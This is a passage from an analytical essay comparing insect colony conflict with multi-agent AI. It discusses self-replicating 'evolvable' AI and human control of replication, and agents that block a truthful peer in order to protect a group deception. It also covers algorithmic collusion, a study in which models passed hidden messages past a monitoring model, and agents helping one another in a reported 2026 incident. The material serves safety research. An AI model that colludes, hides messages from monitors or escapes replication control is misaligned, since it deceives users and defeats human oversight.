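This is a strong objection to using the colony model when one organisation builds and runs the whole group. It is weaker when agents belong to different people, since each owner will want an agent that puts the owner's interests first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* doubts that we can always adjust agents' objectives, and suggests that developers could instead change training data or methods to reduce tendencies that lead to conflict, such as vengefulness or assuming that one side must lose.

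Agents that represent strangers may have almost no interests in common, so a family of bees is not a good model for them either. They are more like the unrelated lineages that share a nest when two *Pristomyrmex* colonies merge. The agents can still cooperate if each gains from it, as unrelated people do when they trade.

A single objective also has drawbacks. The learning agents that Willis and colleagues trained did best with just enough reward sharing to make cooperation worthwhile. With separate scores, a developer can also see which agent did good work. A designer might accept some conflict to get these advantages.

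A language model may not follow an objective written into its prompt, either. In the experiments with shared resources, small changes in wording had large effects. A designer who intends a group to have full overlap may therefore end up with less than full overlap.

### Whether agents reproduce and groups compete

Another objection is that policing, castes and cheater lineages all evolved, whereas AI agents don't normally reproduce. An insect's interests depend on what selection would favour, so an agent outside any process of selection has no interests in this sense.

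This objection doesn't affect the threshold for blocking a peer, which depends only on what the agent is trying to achieve now. But the colony model also includes processes that take generations, such as the spread of the Cape bee lineage and selection for eggs that escape policing. These would apply to agents only if an agent's success affected whether people or computers copied it.

Some biologists consider this possible. They study *evolutionary transitions in individuality*, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as one. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, counts a honey bee colony as such a unit because colonies vary, produce offspring colonies and pass their characteristics on to them. He distinguishes *fraternal* transitions, which join relatives, from *egalitarian* ones, which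 join unlike partners. Bodies and insect colonies arose through fraternal transitions, and the complex cell arose through an egalitarian one, when two kinds of microbe merged.

Rainey describes an experiment in which researchers imposed competition on groups that could not yet reproduce on their own. They put a mixture of red and green bacteria into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both kinds persisted.

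Developers can make agent groups compete in much the same way, and the outcome depends on whether they copy the best agent or the best group. Suppose one group has five agents that share what they learn, and each scores 8. In a second group, four agents share and score 6 each, while the fifth withholds its findings and scores 10. A developer who copies the best agent will copy the one that withholds, while one who copies the best group will choose the first, which scores 40 in total against the second's 34.

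Rainey thinks humans are very unlikely to form reproducing groups like beehives, but considers a union of humans and AI quite feasible. If every child received a device containing what the parents' AI had learned, selection could act on the person and the AI together. This would be an egalitarian transition, meaning a union of unlike units, so it is a poor model for a group of similar agents.

Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that current language models persist and accumulate changes through retraining but do not reproduce independently. AI lineages that did could develop interests that diverged from people's, and keeping a partnership between people and AI stable might then require policing, sanctions or a choice of partners.

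Rainey also suggests that AI could allow firms to reproduce. If a firm stored its knowledge, routines and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, people could copy that system to a new place, where it would recruit new staff. Competition would then favour firms that left many similar descendants. Such an automated firm would be more like a bee colony than today's agent collectives are, because it could divide and pass on its organisation. Rainey presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that firms have begun to reproduce this way.

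Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. The lead author's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* why they think even breeder scenarios could become dangerous. Any imperfect control over reproduction favours systems that escape it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Farmers have kept control of their animals partly because the traits they bred for did not help the animals escape, but breeding AI for intelligence might help it escape.

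The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees about how close this danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he regards current AI development as domestication, because people set the tests and control which systems they copy. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that a deployed language model has no stake in its own propagation. Its future does not depend on whether it succeeds in deceiving anyone, so any apparently selfish deception is only an imitation. He also points out that many AI systems are temporary combinations of specialised models, with no lasting individual that could benefit.

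Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability but argue that the ability could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

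The two sides partly agree. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs could be gravely dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how near current systems are to that point and how much precaution to take. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria for deciding when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

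Ordinary retraining could reproduce one feature of colony conflict. If an agent cheats without being caught and developers use its high score to train the next version, they strengthen both the cheating and the skill at hiding it, even if no agent wants descendants. If developers discard the agent without training on its score, they don't reinforce its methods in this way. The colony model is therefore more useful for agents whose results affect later training than for agents that people use once and delete.

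### Enforcement that protects the wrong result

Policing in a colony benefits the insects that do it, or at least their genes. Honey bee workers would gain by eating each other's eggs even if this were bad for a beekeeper. Similarly, agents that block their peers would protect the group result that their own objectives favor, which may not be what their users want.

For example, suppose a group earns a high score by misleading a user, and one agent could earn a private reward by telling the user the truth. The other agents gain by blocking that agent if their stake in the group's score exceeds their mean stake in their peers' rewards. The formula is the same as before, but here enforcement protects the deception, so better policing would make the user worse off.

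Designers can reply that they decide what counts as the collective's result. If that result matches what the user needs, an agent that protects it also protects the user. But the worse the match, the less the user is protected, and the agents' score may be a poor measure of the user's interests.

Designers can also keep enforcement outside the group. Müller and colleagues recommend that humans retain control over replication. According to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this control must be centralised and complete. It would resemble adult honey bees deciding how much food a larva gets more than workers policing each other, because it prevents an unwanted outcome and does not rely on members noticing it afterwards.

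Outsiders can also exploit a group's enforcement, as parasitic ant queens do when they induce a colony's workers to kill their own mother, the queen. If agents identified defectors by a simple signal, an attacker who could forge that signal might turn them against an agent that was doing its job.

### When cooperation is the problem

Conflict wastes labour and brood in an insect colony, but for people outside a group, cooperation within it can be more dangerous than conflict. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolved robots could do serious harm without human-level intelligence, because many simple robots might accomplish far more together than alone, as ants and wasps do.

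*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines AI *collusion* as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This includes cases where the agents have no conflict to overcome because they all share an objective that people would reject. A group as unified as a body could therefore be the most harmful kind, since no member would gain by exposing the others.

The survey's real-market example is petrol stations in Germany, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in places where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition. The survey takes this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together. These were fairly simple programs with separate owners, so agents can act against their customers without sharing an objective or a model.

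Collusion could also defeat several AI safety methods that use one AI system to check or challenge another, because they rely on the two not cooperating. The survey describes a test by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which one language model tried to pass another a hidden message in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for Mixtral 8x7B. These models are now old. The figures also show an ability to collude rather than a tendency to do so, because the experimenters assigned the models the task.

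Scoring agents separately does not reliably prevent this kind of cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some of the OpenAI agents involved in a July 2026 incident risked failing their own separately scored tasks to help the group. A designer who uses agents' scoring to judge how much their interests overlap may therefore underestimate how much they will help one another.

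The threshold for an agent that monitors others has to include its overlap with the user. Suppose reporting a peer takes 10 units from that peer's private result and saves the user 10. A monitor with an overlap of 0.3 with the user and 0.225 with its peers gains 0.75 by reporting. If its overlap with its peers were 0.5, it would lose 2 by reporting. A monitor with no stake in its peers' results would gain by reporting if it gave the user's result any weight and reporting took nothing from its own result.

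This favours monitors from outside the group, but it is harder to decide which model they should run on. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may be more likely to act as they do, including by colluding. A monitor on a different model might avoid that but miss what the agents are telling each other. In the hidden-message experiments, the models succeeded far more often when they shared background knowledge that the watching model lacked.
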